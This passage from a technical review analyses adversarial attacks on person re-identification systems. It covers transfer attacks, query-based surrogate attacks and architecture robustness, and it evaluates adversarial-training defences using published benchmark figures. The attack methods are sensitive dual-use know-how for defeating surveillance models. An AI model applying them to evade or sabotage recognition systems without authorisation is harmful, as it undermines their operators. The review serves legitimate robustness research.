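| Cross-model and test | DukeMTMC-reID | new, Market-1501 | 21.6% | 8.7% | 59.7% |
| Cross-dataset | Market-1501 | familiar, Market-1501 | 77.6% | 24.9% | 67.9% |
| Cross-dataset and test | VIPeR | familiar, Market-1501 | 38.0% | 21.0% | 44.7% |
| Cross-model and dataset | Market-1501 | new, Market-1501 | 76.7% | 23.3% | 69.6% |
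| All three | VIPeR | new, Market-1501 | 38.0% | 18.5% | 51.3% |

A new architecture alone does little to weaken the attack. When the dataset changes, the attack even does slightly better against new architectures than against familiar ones, although the familiar group has only three models and one of them is hard to attack. The attack weakens much more when the photos and the target's training set are both new, with mAP under attack rising from 7.7% to 23.3%.

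Cross-test attacks look weaker still by drop rate, partly because clean scores are low. On DukeMTMC-reID queries, mAP after the attack is nearly the same whether the target was trained on that dataset or on Market-1501. The Market-1501 model already scored poorly on these queries before the attack, so it had less mAP to lose. VIPeR is also small, with only two photos per person, so fewer images of other people can outrank a true match.

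The paper's abstract reports an advantage of 20.0% in the cross-model and dataset setting, while its introduction reports 21.5%. Both figures are percentage-point differences in drop rate, but they compare the attack with different competitors. Its drop rate of 69.6% is 20 points above that of PDCL-Attack, a text-guided classification attack, and 21.5 points above that of Ding and colleagues' universal perturbation. PDCL-Attack was the stronger competitor, so the abstract's figure is the right one for a claim about the previous best. The 11.3-point advantage with all three changes agrees with the results.

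But the earlier attacks in these comparisons used only one surrogate and one dataset. When Bian and colleagues gave the universal perturbation all three surrogates and datasets, its drop rate rose from 48.1% to 62.0%, and their own attack's advantage over it shrank to 7.6 points. Their generator reached 64.0% with the same surrogates and datasets but without meta-learning. Most of the improvement over earlier attacks therefore comes from using more varied models and photos, and at most about six points come from meta-learning's simulated tasks.

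### Vision-language models as surrogates and targets

Models such as CLIP learn from hundreds of millions of captioned images, so their features should be less tied to any one pedestrian dataset. *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion* uses this kind of model to guide a generator. The method starts from a sentence with five blanks, for the person's top, lower clothing, hairstyle, shoes and carried items. Five small networks turn the image features into artificial words that fill the blanks. A fixed sentence is practical for re-identification because the same five attributes apply to every photo, whereas a cat and a truck have few attributes in common.

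For each attribute $i$, let $S_i$ be the artificial word for the clean photo, $S_i'$ the one for the attacked photo, and $S_i^n$ the least similar word in the batch. The generator minimises

$$L_i=\max\big(0,\;\lVert S_i'-S_i^n\rVert-\lVert S_i'-S_i\rVert+\alpha\big),$$

with $\alpha$ as the margin. It adds the five losses to a similar loss on the surrogate's features. The aim is to disturb every attribute instead of only the most distinctive one.

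In the cross-model and dataset setting, the attack left an average mAP of 21.2%, slightly less than Bian and colleagues' 23.3% on the same eight models, although it used photos from only one dataset. An ablation suggests that the improvement comes mainly from attacking a second, quite different model rather than from the attributes. Attacking the surrogate's features alone left 45.8%. Adding a loss on the vision-language model's ordinary image features lowered this to 27.9%, a text embedding of the whole person gave 25.9%, and the five attributes gave 21.2%. The image-feature loss, which uses no text, therefore achieved nearly three quarters of the full reduction.

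The attack also works on CLIP-ReID. It cut the model's rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 from 95.5% to 40.8%, while Bian and colleagues' attack cut it to 53.7%. The stronger attack had an advantage because its guiding model was also a CLIP-ReID network, trained on DukeMTMC-reID. Even so, CLIP-ReID kept over a third of its mAP under that attack, more than most of the older models did.

Some recent methods from other retrieval tasks could also apply to person re-identification. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) attacks searches between images and captions by changing both the pixels and the words, which would be relevant to systems that find a person from a written description. *DiffHash* (2025) uses a text-guided diffusion model, a type of image generator, to attack systems that store images as short binary codes. Its score measures impersonation, meaning whether the attacked query retrieves images related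 to a chosen target. Both papers concern general photo collections. Pedestrian crops are small and all show the same kind of object, so they may be harder or easier to attack.

### Learning from the returned lists

An attacker who can submit photos to the target can use the ranked lists it returns to build a better surrogate. *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* trains a surrogate to reproduce the target's ranking, first on samples taken from the whole list and then on the top results.

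*QAIR* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) trains a surrogate without a dataset of the attacker's own. The attacker submits one arbitrary image, receives 1,000 results, chooses ten spread evenly over the list and submits each of those. Two more rounds bring the total to 1,111 queries. Each submitted image forms triplets with pairs of its results, one ranked above the other. A triplet loss then trains the surrogate to reproduce that order, using the target's ranking in place of identity labels.

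The lists can also correct the attack as it proceeds. The attacker sees only the top $K$ images, without distances, and wants none of the original ones to remain. Counting the survivors is a poor guide because small changes often leave the count as it was. Li and colleagues therefore give position $i$ the weight

$$\omega_i=\frac{2^{K-i}-1}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}(2^{K-j}-1)}.$$

For each original image still in the list, the attacker multiplies the weights of its old and new positions, then adds these products to get the loss. With $K=16$, the first position has a weight of about 0.5 and the third about 0.125. If the original top image drops to third place, its contribution to the loss falls from about 0.25 to 0.06, so the attacker can see progress long before the image leaves the list.

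The surrogate suggests a direction $u$ in which to change the pixels, and two queries show whether it helps:

$$\hat{g}=\frac{L(\hat{x}+\sigma u)-L(\hat{x})}{\sigma}\,u$$

The attacker moves along $u$ or against it, depending on the sign of the difference in loss. If the loss stays the same, the attacker doubles the trial step $\sigma$.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on photos of birds, products and clothes, and on a commercial search engine, but not on people. The perturbation budget was 0.05 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or about 13 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack replaced all 16 top results for 90% of the product photos and 92% of the clothing photos, using 35 queries on average. It succeeded on 69% of the bird photos and needed 93 queries. These counts exclude the 1,111 queries for the surrogate, which the attacker makes only once. A general-purpose attack that uses only final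 decisions succeeded on slightly more of the clothing photos, 95%, but needed about 3,000 queries per photo.

The copied surrogate helps less than the effort of building it suggests. With the simple count as the loss, attacks using the copied surrogate succeeded 37% of the time on birds and 84% on products, compared with 32% and 81% for an ordinary network trained on ImageNet. Replacing the count with the weighted loss raised the success rate on birds from 37% to 69%.

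Li and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may fail when the gallery holds many relevant images. Their results fit this, since the bird dataset has about 59 photos per species and the other two have about five per item. Market-1501 lies in between, with about 15 true matches per query from other cameras and more from the same one. The success criterion is too lenient for someone who wants to hide, because 16 new photos of the same person would count as a complete replacement of the list.

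## Global, part-based and attention models under attack

The damage an attack does also depends on how the target model turns an image into features. Papers on attacks usually classify models as global, part-based or attention-based, and several conclude that one type is more robust than another, but these conclusions often conflict. The models differ in much more than their type, and some experiments use white-box attacks while others use transferred ones.

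### How the models build their features

A global ResNet-50 shrinks the image in stages to a coarse grid called the feature map. For a crop of 256 by 128 pixels, the standard network produces a grid of 8 by 4 positions, each holding 2,048 numbers. Averaging over the 32 positions gives the feature vector. IDE, the simplest model of this kind, is a ResNet-50 that learns to classify the training identities. BOT, short for "bag of tricks", uses nearly the same network with better training methods.

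PCB, the Part-based Convolutional Baseline, cuts the feature map into six horizontal stripes and averages the features in each stripe into one vector. A standing person's head usually falls in the top stripe and their shoes in the bottom one. During training, each stripe has its own classifier, which must identify the person from that stripe alone. For the search, the system joins the six vectors end to end.

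Fixed stripes can cover different body parts in two images when the detector's box cuts off the feet or leaves empty space above the head. To align them, AlignedReID calculates the distance from every stripe of one image to every stripe of the other. It arranges these distances in a table and finds the path with the smallest total distance from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down. The second stripe of one image can then match the third stripe of the other. Training uses this local distance, and the search can use the global vector alone or combine it with the local distance.

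MGN, the Multiple Granularity Network, splits a ResNet-50 into three branches after the early layers. One branch keeps the feature map whole, another cuts it into two stripes, and the last cuts it into three. The search uses a global vector from each branch and the five stripe vectors.

Attention models learn how much weight to give each position or feature. HACNN (Harmonious Attention CNN) weights both and selects several regions for separate processing. Mancs adds attention to a ResNet-50. Vision transformers such as TransReID combine patches mainly through attention. PAT, the Part-Aware Transformer, adds tokens for parts of the image and is designed to perform well on unfamiliar datasets.

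The categories overlap. Wang and colleagues list HACNN with the part-based models, while Bian and colleagues list it with the attention-based ones. AlignedReID and MGN count as part-based, although both also compute global vectors.

### Why separate parts might help

Suppose a system computes six part vectors, scales each to length 1, and ranks by the average of the six cosine similarities. The query has a similarity of 0.9 to its true match in every part and 0.5 to an impostor. If an attack reverses the query's vector in $k$ parts, the similarities in those parts change sign. An image with similarity $s$ in every part then has the total

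$$S_k=\frac{(6-k)s-ks}{6}=s\,\frac{6-2k}{6}.$$

Reversing parts multiplies both totals by the same factor, so the true match stays ahead as long as that factor is positive. With two parts reversed, it still leads by 0.30 to 0.17. With three, both totals are zero. The impostor comes first only with four or more parts reversed, for instance at −0.17 against −0.30 for the true match.

A global model has no such threshold. Its vector is an average over all positions, so a few positions with very large values can determine the vector's direction. In the part-based system above, each stripe contributes a sixth of the total, however large its values are.

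An attacker can do better than reversing the query's vector. Let $t$ and $i$ be the vectors of the true match and the impostor in one part, and suppose their similarity to each other is 0.5. Pointing the query's vector along $i-t$ gives it a similarity of −0.5 to the true match and 0.5 to the impostor. The impostor then leads by 1.0 in that part, compared with 0.4 after a reversal. Two such parts outweigh the other four, in each of which the true match leads by 0.4. The number of parts an attacker must change therefore depends on the direction of the attack, although real networks may be unable to produce either the reversed vector or this one, since pooled features often contain no negative numbers.

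The protection is also weaker than the example suggests because the budget limits each pixel separately. Changing the pixels around the shoes doesn't use up the budget for the head, so a perturbation covering the whole image can attack all six parts at full strength.

The parts are also not really separate, because PCB divides the feature map rather than the photo. Each position in a ResNet-50's last feature map depends on a window over 400 pixels high, taller than the whole input, although pixels near the centre of the window count most. A change to the jacket can therefore alter the features of the shoe stripe. This overlap helps the attacker when changing one pixel damages several stripes at once, but if raising the pixel's value damages one stripe and repairs another, the attacker has to compromise. Parts should offer more protection against a change confined to one region than against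 noise over the whole image.

### PCB and a global ResNet-50 under the same attacks

Zheng and colleagues ran their classification attacks and their opposite-direction feature attack on both PCB and the global ResNet-50. The table gives rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501, which was 88.56% for the global model and 92.70% for PCB before the attacks.

| Attack | Global, ε = 8 | PCB, ε = 8 | Global, ε = 16 | PCB, ε = 16 |
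|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, most probable class | 38.75% | 73.16% | 8.49% | 37.11% |
| Iterated, most probable class | 28.12% | 79.57% | 10.87% | 73.04% |
| Iterated, least probable class | 29.90% | 81.77% | 4.87% | 72.51% |
| Opposite-direction feature attack | 11.02% | 60.57% | 0.68% | 34.00% |

PCB looks far more robust than the global model. With a budget of 16, the feature attack makes the global model useless, but PCB still returns a correct first result in a third of searches. The iterated classification attacks barely work on PCB. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless present the result as evidence that accurate models are less robust than expected, because PCB still lost most of its rank-1 accuracy.

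The two systems differ in input size as well as in their use of stripes. The global model received images of 256 by 128 pixels, while PCB normally uses images 384 pixels high. A larger input gives an attacker more pixels to change, which should make PCB easier to attack. But if the system resizes the image after the attacker saves it, the resizing blurs the perturbation.

PCB also has six classifier heads, so a classification attack has to combine their outputs. If it targets the combined score, it can change the predicted class by moving the features of a few stripes, and the search can still use the features of the others.

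Another possible difference is flipping. According to Wang and colleagues, PCB combines the features of an image with those of its mirror image at test time. If the attacker optimises the perturbation only for the original image, the mirror image contains a flipped version that was not optimised for it. An attacker who knows about the flipping can include both images when computing the gradient, so flipping is not a real defence.

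The results suggest that the attacks did not work properly on PCB. At a budget of 16, a single step reduced rank-1 by 36 points more than the iterated attack on the same objective, while on the global model the two were within 2.4 points of each other. A single step fits the attacked network less closely, so its perturbation may survive better when the system applies a processing step that the attacker left out. It also changes nearly every pixel by the full budget, whereas many short steps can partly cancel each other out.

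At the smallest budget, ε = 2, all four attacks left PCB with a rank-1 accuracy of 88.0% to 88.1%, about 4.6 points below the clean score. Attacks this different are unlikely to do equal damage, and on the global model their results ranged from 81.1% to 83.9%. Most of the loss on PCB probably came from something common to all four runs, such as image resizing or a difference in how the clean test handled flipping.

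A fair test would give both models the same backbone, input size and training, and would compute the gradient through every step the system applies to an image. Without these controls, PCB's 34.00% may be due more to the attack than to the model's use of stripes.

### White-box attacks on six architectures

Wang and colleagues attacked PCB at the same budget of 16 and got a very different result. They trained their mis-ranking generator with full access to each target model and compared the generator with GAP and PGD. The table shows rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501.

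| Model | Clean | Mis-ranking | GAP | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDE (global, ResNet-50) | 83.1% | 3.7% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| DenseNet-121 (global) | 89.9% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| MuDeep (global, Inception-v3) | 73.0% | 1.7% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| PCB (stripes) | 88.6% | 5.0% | 6.8% | 6.1% |
| AlignedReID (global and stripes) | 91.8% | 1.4% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| HACNN (attention and regions) | 90.6% | 0.9% | 2.3% | 6.1% |

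All three attacks reduce PCB's rank-1 accuracy to between 5.0% and 6.8%, so its stripes do not protect it from an attacker with full access. PCB has the highest rank-1 accuracy in the mis-ranking column, but its score of at least 5.0% contradicts the paper's remark that every model falls below 3.9%.

PCB's lead is too small to mean much. IDE has a slightly higher mAP after the attack, 4.4% against 4.3%, and because its clean mAP was lower, it also keeps a larger share of its clean score (7.0% against 6.1%). On CUHK03, the mis-ranking attack reduces rank-1 to 0.2% for PCB and 0.4% for IDE. Wang and colleagues also name MuDeep as one of the two most robust models, although its 1.7% on Market-1501 is less than half of IDE's 3.7%.

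The models' order of robustness also changes with the attack. AlignedReID withstands GAP and PGD best but is among the weakest against mis-ranking. Its CUHK03 results can't be used to check this, because the rank-1, rank-5 and rank-10 figures are identical to its Market-1501 figures, which looks like a copying error.

Training can matter as much as architecture. Wang and colleagues also attacked versions of IDE trained partly on generated images. One version, which used the image generator SPGAN, had a clean rank-1 of 84.3%, slightly higher than the ordinary IDE's. Under the mis-ranking attack, it fell to 1.5%, which was 2.2 points below the ordinary IDE. That gap is larger than PCB's lead over IDE.

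*Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks on Deep Feature-based Retrieval with GAN* provides stronger evidence for part-based features. It compares a ResNet-50 with the part-based MGN under an attack with a budget of about 26. On Market-1501, the attack cut mAP from 72.2% to 1.0% for the ResNet-50 and from 87.0% to 11.6% for MGN. The right person still appeared in the top ten results in 28.3% of searches with MGN, compared with 3.0% with the ResNet-50. The gap was smaller on DukeMTMC-reID, where mAP after the attack was 4.5% for MGN and 0.9% for the ResNet-50.

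The paper suggests that MGN's mixture of global and local information could explain its robustness. But Gaussian noise of the same level also lowered MGN's mAP on Market-1501 by only 4.4 points, compared with 18.5 for the ResNet-50, so some of MGN's advantage may come from its training or a general tolerance of noise. The advantage is also of limited practical use, since MGN still lost 87% of its mAP under attack.

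### Does attention make a model weaker or stronger?

HACNN has the lowest rank-1 accuracy under the mis-ranking attack, and Wang and colleagues suggest that attention may make models easier to attack. Their PGD results do not support this, because HACNN's rank-1 accuracy under that attack was 6.1%, higher than any global model's.

Bai and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their transfer test on Market-1501, with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attention model HACNN kept an mAP of 43.5%, or 58% of its clean score, and Mancs, which also uses attention, kept 34.7%, or 42%. The three baseline models, which have no attention, kept about a third of their clean scores. Bai and colleagues suggest attention as a possible reason but say it remains unclear which components are robust and why.

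The difference between white-box and transferred attacks can't fully explain why the two papers disagree about HACNN. Bai and colleagues never attacked HACNN with its own gradients, so their finding that it resists transferred attacks is compatible with its collapse in the white-box test. But HACNN also did poorly when Wang and colleagues transferred perturbations from AlignedReID, keeping a rank-1 of just 14.8% while PCB kept 31.7%.

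The retests by Bian and colleagues offer a better explanation. They trained several attacks on one IDE surrogate model and tested them on other architectures with the same budget of 8. The surrogate and targets were all trained on DukeMTMC-reID. The table gives the share of clean mAP that each target kept under attack.

| Attack | BOT | MGN | HACNN | TransReID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaAttack | 20% | 87% | 91% | 95% |
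| BIA | 19% | 88% | 70% | 90% |
| Mis-ranking | 19% | 13% | 15% | 43% |

MetaAttack uses a universal perturbation, and BIA is a generator from research on classifiers. BOT has the same ResNet-50 backbone as the surrogate and kept about a fifth of its mAP under each of the three attacks. HACNN kept 91% of its mAP under MetaAttack but only 15% under mis-ranking, although the surrogate and budget were the same. MGN shows the same pattern, though it lacks HACNN's kind of attention.

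HACNN's resistance depends largely on whether the perturbation exploits details of the surrogate or patterns that many networks respond to. HACNN differs a lot from ResNet-50, so a perturbation that closely fits ResNet-50 mostly fails against HACNN. Bai and colleagues' iterated attack probably produced such perturbations, since it fits a separate perturbation to the surrogate for each image. The mis-ranking generator has to learn patterns that work on many images, and these seem to transfer better to other networks.

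The results for Mancs fit this explanation. Its backbone is a ResNet-50, like the surrogate, and it resisted the transferred images less well than HACNN. When Bai and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained with the triplet loss as the surrogate, Mancs and a plain DenseNet-121 both kept 62% of their mAP, so attention gave Mancs no visible advantage in that test.

An attacker can also reduce HACNN's advantage by using more surrogates. Perturbations made with momentum on three baseline models together lowered HACNN's mAP to 30.5%, compared with 38.0% when the same method used a single ResNet-50. The result of a transfer test therefore depends on the attack and the surrogates as well as on the target's architecture.

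### Transformers under transferred attacks

Bian and colleagues' own attack used IDE, PCB and a vision transformer (ViT) as surrogates. The left half of the table shows new architectures trained on DukeMTMC-reID, like the surrogates. In the right half, both the architecture and the dataset, Market-1501, are new. "Kept" is the share of clean mAP that remained after an attack with a budget of 8.

| Target | Type | mAP, DukeMTMC-reID | Kept | mAP, Market-1501 | Kept |
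|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOT | global | 76.2% → 5.1% | 7% | 85.4% → 24.3% | 28% |
| LSRO | global | 55.0% → 1.4% | 3% | 77.2% → 14.2% | 18% |
| MuDeep | global | 43.0% → 7.2% | 17% | 49.9% → 6.2% | 12% |
| AlignedReID | part-based | 69.7% → 6.5% | 9% | 79.1% → 27.7% | 35% |
| MGN | part-based | 66.2% → 3.2% | 5% | 82.1% → 24.0% | 29% |
| HACNN | attention | 60.2% → 4.9% | 8% | 75.2% → 11.5% | 15% |
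| TransReID | transformer | 79.6% → 13.8% | 17% | 86.6% → 37.9% | 44% |
| PAT | transformer | 70.6% → 19.9% | 28% | 78.4% → 40.5% | 52% |

Whether a model is global or part-based is a poor predictor of how well it withstands attack. On DukeMTMC-reID, both part-based models fall within the range of the global ones. On Market-1501, MGN and BOT keep almost the same share of their performance under attack. HACNN does worse there than either, so "attention-based" is also not a useful category when it covers both HACNN and the transformers.

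The two transformers keep the largest shares of their mAP in both halves of the table. The same is true when the attacker knows the architecture but not the training set. In that test on Market-1501, IDE's mAP fell from 75.5% to 10.8%, which is 14% of its original value. PCB's fell from 70.7% to 25.5% (36%), and ViT's fell from 86.5% to 38.4% (44%).

PCB has a considerable advantage over IDE in that test, but better training seems to help a ResNet-50 almost as much. BOT, also a global model, kept 28% of its mAP on the same dataset, twice IDE's share. This comparison slightly favours BOT because its exact architecture was not among the surrogates.

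On the unfamiliar VIPeR dataset, PCB kept 66% of its mAP after the attack, ViT 60% and IDE 35%. But PCB's clean mAP there was only 33.0%, so ViT still scored higher after the attack, at 30.7% against 21.9%.

Perturbations transfer less well to transformers, but retests by Bian and colleagues do not support the explanation that this is because most surrogates are convolutional networks. If that were the reason, adding a transformer to the surrogates should help more against transformers than against other targets. Bian and colleagues gave the mis-ranking generator ViT and PCB as extra surrogates, along with two more datasets. On DukeMTMC-reID, mAP under attack fell from 14.4% to 6.8% for BOT and from 34.5% to 16.3% for TransReID, a relative drop of 53% in both cases.

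*Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion* reports a similar result. On Market-1501, its attack left TransReID with an mAP of 38.0% and PAT with 35.4%, while none of the other six models kept more than 24.1%. TransReID and PAT kept this advantage even though the attack was guided by a transformer version of CLIP-ReID.

Differences in which image regions models rely on may also limit transfer. Bian and colleagues made heat maps of the regions that contribute most to a model's features, and found that different architectures concentrate on different parts of the person. The attack mainly shifted a model's focus to another part of the body, but disrupted more of the person when random erasing was added. Erasing lowered mAP on Market-1501 by about three points for BOT, MGN and TransReID, but did not help against AlignedReID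 or HACNN. Differences in focus can therefore explain only a small part of the gap between architectures.

Bian and colleagues also tested the classifier heads by attacking training images from DukeMTMC-reID and measuring how often each model still predicted the right identity. BOT was right for 33.4% of the images and TransReID for 33.5%. The two appear equally robust by this measure, although TransReID kept more than twice as large a share of its mAP in the search test. The two tests used different images, so their scores are not directly comparable, but classification accuracy is evidently a poor guide to which architecture will rank better under attack.

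These tests only show how well transformers resist perturbations made for other models. An attack computed with a transformer's own gradients could still succeed. HACNN withstood some transferred attacks almost completely, yet its rank-1 accuracy fell to 0.9% in a white-box test.

Transformers differ in how well they resist transferred attacks. PASS is a transformer pretrained on unlabeled photos of people. On Market-1501, the attack by Bian and colleagues cut its mAP from 92.2% to 15.9%, leaving 17% of its clean score. CLIP-ReID, which builds on CLIP, fell from 89.6% to 46.8% and kept 52%. PASS had the higher clean score but kept a smaller share of it than BOT, a ResNet-50. A transformer's training may therefore matter at least as much as its architecture.

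## Training a model to withstand ranking attacks

Most of the models discussed so far learned only from ordinary photos, so their results don't show how an attack fares against a system whose owner expects one. The main defence is adversarial training, in which the owner attacks the training images and trains the model to recognise the people in them anyway. For a ranking model, this involves two objectives:

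$$\delta_\theta(x)=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L_{\text{attack}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)\big),\qquad \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{train}}\big(x+\delta_\theta(x)\big)\big]$$

Training a model to withstand ranking attacks involves two steps. The first step finds the perturbation that most distorts the distances used to rank images. The second adjusts the parameters θ so that the usual training loss stays low on the attacked images. The worst perturbation changes as θ changes, but the first defence for person re-identification did not account for this.

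### A fixed set of attacked images

Bai and colleagues proposed a defence in four steps. They train an ordinary model, attack every training image with a metric attack on that model, merge the attacked images with the originals, and train a replacement model on the combined set. Bouniot and colleagues later called this offline adversarial training, because a frozen model supplies all the attacked images.

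The defence seemed to work very well. Gallery images perturbed to attack a DenseNet-121 had cut the mAP of an ordinary ResNet-50 on Market-1501 from 77.5% to 24.7%. The retrained ResNet-50 reached 70.5% on the same images. Even on images made to attack the original ResNet-50, retraining raised mAP from 0.37% to 74.1%. The defence lowered mAP on clean images by less than one point, though the ResNet-50 trained with the triplet loss lost eight.

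The flaw is that all the test images came from attacks on undefended models. Suppose a model recognises people mainly by pattern A in the pixels, and the stored perturbations disrupt A. Retraining can make the model rely on pattern B instead. The stored images then do little harm, but a new attack can disrupt B just as easily. In the formula above, offline training uses $\delta_{\theta_0}(x)$ throughout, where $\theta_0$ are the old model's parameters.

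Bouniot and colleagues reproduced the defence and attacked the retrained model with its own gradients. The table gives mAP on Market-1501 under the attacks described earlier, with the Euclidean distance and a budget of 5.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Clean | Single-guide I-FGSM | Self Metric Attack | Furthest-Negative Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.02% | 3.20% | 2.34% | 0.53% |
| Offline | 70.11% | 2.57% | 1.66% | 0.58% |
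| Online, with SMA | 68.08% | 21.67% | 25.92% | 11.77% |
| Online, with FNA | 69.95% | 26.33% | 29.45% | 16.76% |

Offline training lowered clean mAP by six points and gave essentially no protection. Two of the three attacks did slightly more damage to the retrained model than to the ordinary one. Unlike the original experiment, the retest attacks queries instead of gallery images, and its reproduced model lost more clean accuracy. But its results agree with a comparison that Zhou and colleagues reprint, in which the model trained offline had an mAP of 0.30% under FNA at a budget of 8.

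*Person Re-identification Method Based on Color Attack and Joint Defence* (Gong, Huang and Chen, 2022) provides contrary evidence. It reports an mAP of 47.4% for offline training under SMA, compared with 20.0% for an undefended model. Both figures include re-ranking, so they are hard to compare with the table. The paper's SMA was also weaker. Before re-ranking, it left the undefended model with an mAP of 11.1%, compared with 2.3% for Bouniot and colleagues' version with the same budget and number of steps.

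### New attacks at every training step

Online adversarial training computes new perturbations for each batch, using the current model. This is standard for classifiers, but metric attacks need guides, and a random batch may contain only one photo of each person. For each batch, Bouniot and colleagues therefore draw extra photos from the training set to serve as guides, attack the images in the batch, and update the model on the attacked versions.

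They trained one model with SMA, which needs no guides, and another with FNA, using four pushing guides and one pulling guide. The FNA-trained model kept an mAP of 16.8% under FNA, about 30 times the undefended model's score, though only a quarter of its own clean score. It also withstood SMA better than the SMA-trained model did. Training on a stronger attack therefore helped against a weaker one not used in training. Clean mAP fell more on DukeMTMC-reID, from 64.9% to 57.1%.

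Gong and colleagues tested the online method against a transferred attack. They used the mis-ranking generator of Wang and colleagues to make perturbations on a ResNet-50, then applied them to a DenseNet. Without a defence, the attack reduced mAP from 72.2% to 15.8%. With online training, mAP started lower, at 66.9%, but fell only to 46.4%. The defence also reduced accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset in one of two tests without an attack. When the model was trained on Market-1501 and searched DukeMTMC-reID, the defence lowered rank-1 from 36.1% to 23.6%. When it was trained on DukeMTMC-reID and searched Market-1501, mAP barely changed.

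Other groups have varied the attacks used in training. Yang, Weng and colleagues trained models against attacks that are themselves learned in *Towards Robust Person Re-identification by Defending Against Universal Attackers* (2022). Wei, Pan and colleagues proposed DAS, which changes the attack budget during training, in *Towards Robust Person Re-Identification by Adversarial Training With Dynamic Attack Strategy* (2024).

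### Robustness stored in the classifier head

Zhou and colleagues pointed out in November 2025 that discarding the classifier head after adversarial training has a drawback for re-identification. The class condition from the earlier section on labels and rankings suggests why. A movement $v$ of the features changes the predicted class only if it goes far enough in the direction $w_b-w_a$, the difference between two weight vectors.

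Training can keep an attack from changing the predicted identity from $a$ to $b$ by making the network respond less to small pixel changes, which shortens the feature shift $v$. It can also rotate the weight vectors until $w_b-w_a$ is nearly perpendicular to the directions in which an attacker can move the features. Only the shorter $v$ also protects the ranking, because the weight vectors are discarded before images are ranked.

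To test whether the head contributes to the network's robustness, Zhou and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 classification dataset. It classified 54.0% of the images correctly under a PGD attack. They then froze the rest of the network and retrained only the head on clean images, which lowered accuracy under attack to 50.8%. For a ResNet-50, accuracy under attack fell from 53.1% to 50.2%.

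The effect is real but small, since the model kept about 94% of its robust accuracy after the change of head. Clean accuracy also rose slightly, by 0.8 points for the ResNet-18, so some of the loss may be due to the familiar trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The experiment replaces one head with another and keeps the same ten classes, so it can't measure what happens when the head is removed and the model is tested on people it didn't see in training.

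Zhou and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 models trained on Market-1501, a person re-identification dataset. They trained one with classification attacks and the other with the metric attack FNA. At an attack budget of 8, the model trained with classification attacks had an mAP of 36.3% under SMA and 26.2% under FNA. The model trained with FNA had 45.4% and 28.4%, and its mAP on clean images was also three points higher.

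Metric attacks are thus the better choice for training, but their advantage is surprisingly small against FNA, the attack used to train the second model. The choice between a classification objective and a metric objective can determine whether the search still works under attack, but it matters much less for defense, probably because training against either one makes the features less sensitive to small changes in the pixels.

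### What a recent defence achieves

Zhou and colleagues' full defence appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026. It starts from online training with FNA and adds four things:

- A diffusion model generates extra training images for people who have few photos, or whose photos come mostly from one camera.
- The method varies the strength of the perturbations and slightly softens the identity labels.
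- A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell the features of attacked images from those of clean ones, and the main network learns to make them indistinguishable.
- Each update has to work on a part of the batch held back from a trial update, much as in Bian and colleagues' meta-learning attack.

The second addition computes an attacked image $\hat{x}$ with a budget of 5, enlarges the perturbation by a factor of 1.5 and mixes the result with the clean image $x$, which gets a random weight $\omega$ between 0.3 and 0.8. Together these steps amount to

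$$x^{\text{adv}}=x+1.5\,(1-\omega)(\hat{x}-x).$$

The final perturbation is 0.3 to 1.05 times the original one, which corresponds to budgets from 1.5 to 5.25. All tests use larger budgets than training does.

The next table compares the mAP of a ResNet-50 on Market-1501 under different defences, with a budget of 8 and 16 attack steps. Zhou and colleagues took the figures for earlier defences from the DAS paper.

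| Defence | Clean | FNA | SMA | Single-guide I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.49% | 0.20% | 0.27% | 1.25% |
| Coarser pixel values and smoothing | 77.22% | 1.33% | 6.98% | 6.31% |
| Offline training | 76.85% | 0.30% | 0.45% | 1.41% |
| Online training, earlier version | 69.69% | 8.57% | 22.85% | 17.97% |
| DAS | 69.79% | 12.70% | 32.14% | 22.33% |
| Online training, new baseline | 67.20% | 28.38% | 45.38% | 33.97% |
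| Full method | 68.50% | 31.99% | 50.13% | 37.61% |

Under the strongest attack, the full method keeps an mAP of 32.0% and a rank-1 of 55.2%, so it still puts the right person first in just over half of searches. An undefended system is useless at the same budget. With a budget of 10, the full method's mAP falls to 24.8% and its rank-1 to 45.9%.

The comparison with DAS overstates what the new components contribute. Almost 16 points of the 19-point advantage under FNA come from the new baseline, which is plain online training with FNA, and the four additions together contribute 3.6 points. It is unclear why the new baseline does so much better than the earlier version of the same idea, but training details evidently matter. Changing the baseline's batch size from 256 to 32 images raised its mAP under FNA from 23.1% to 30.7%, about twice the gain from all four additions.

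### The cost in clean accuracy and training time

On Market-1501, the full method lowers clean mAP by ten points but rank-1 by only four, from 92.0% to 88.2%. The drop is much larger on MSMT17, a harder dataset, where clean mAP falls from 48.1% to 23.4% and rank-1 from 76.6% to 49.8%. In return, the model keeps an mAP of 10.6% under FNA. An owner would have to expect a lot of attacks to accept this, because the defended system ranks the wrong person first in about half of ordinary searches. A larger network doesn't solve the problem. With a ResNet-101 on Market-1501, the defence lowers clean mAP by 16 points, and the defended model is hardly more robust than the ResNet-50.

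Training also takes longer, because every batch needs its own multi-step attack. One pass through Market-1501 takes 21 seconds for ordinary training, 329 seconds for the baseline and 546 seconds for the full method. Over Zhou and colleagues' 120 passes, the totals are about 40 minutes, 11 hours and 18 hours. They describe the last two as comparable, although the full method takes two thirds longer, and the diffusion model needs training as well.

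### Differences between people and between datasets

Zhou and colleagues argue that adversarial training treats people unequally, because the number of training photos per person depends on how often someone walked past the cameras, and many photos are nearly identical frames from one video. The generated images are meant to reduce this imbalance. Used alone, they raised the baseline's mAP under FNA by 1.5 points and slightly lowered its mAP on clean images.

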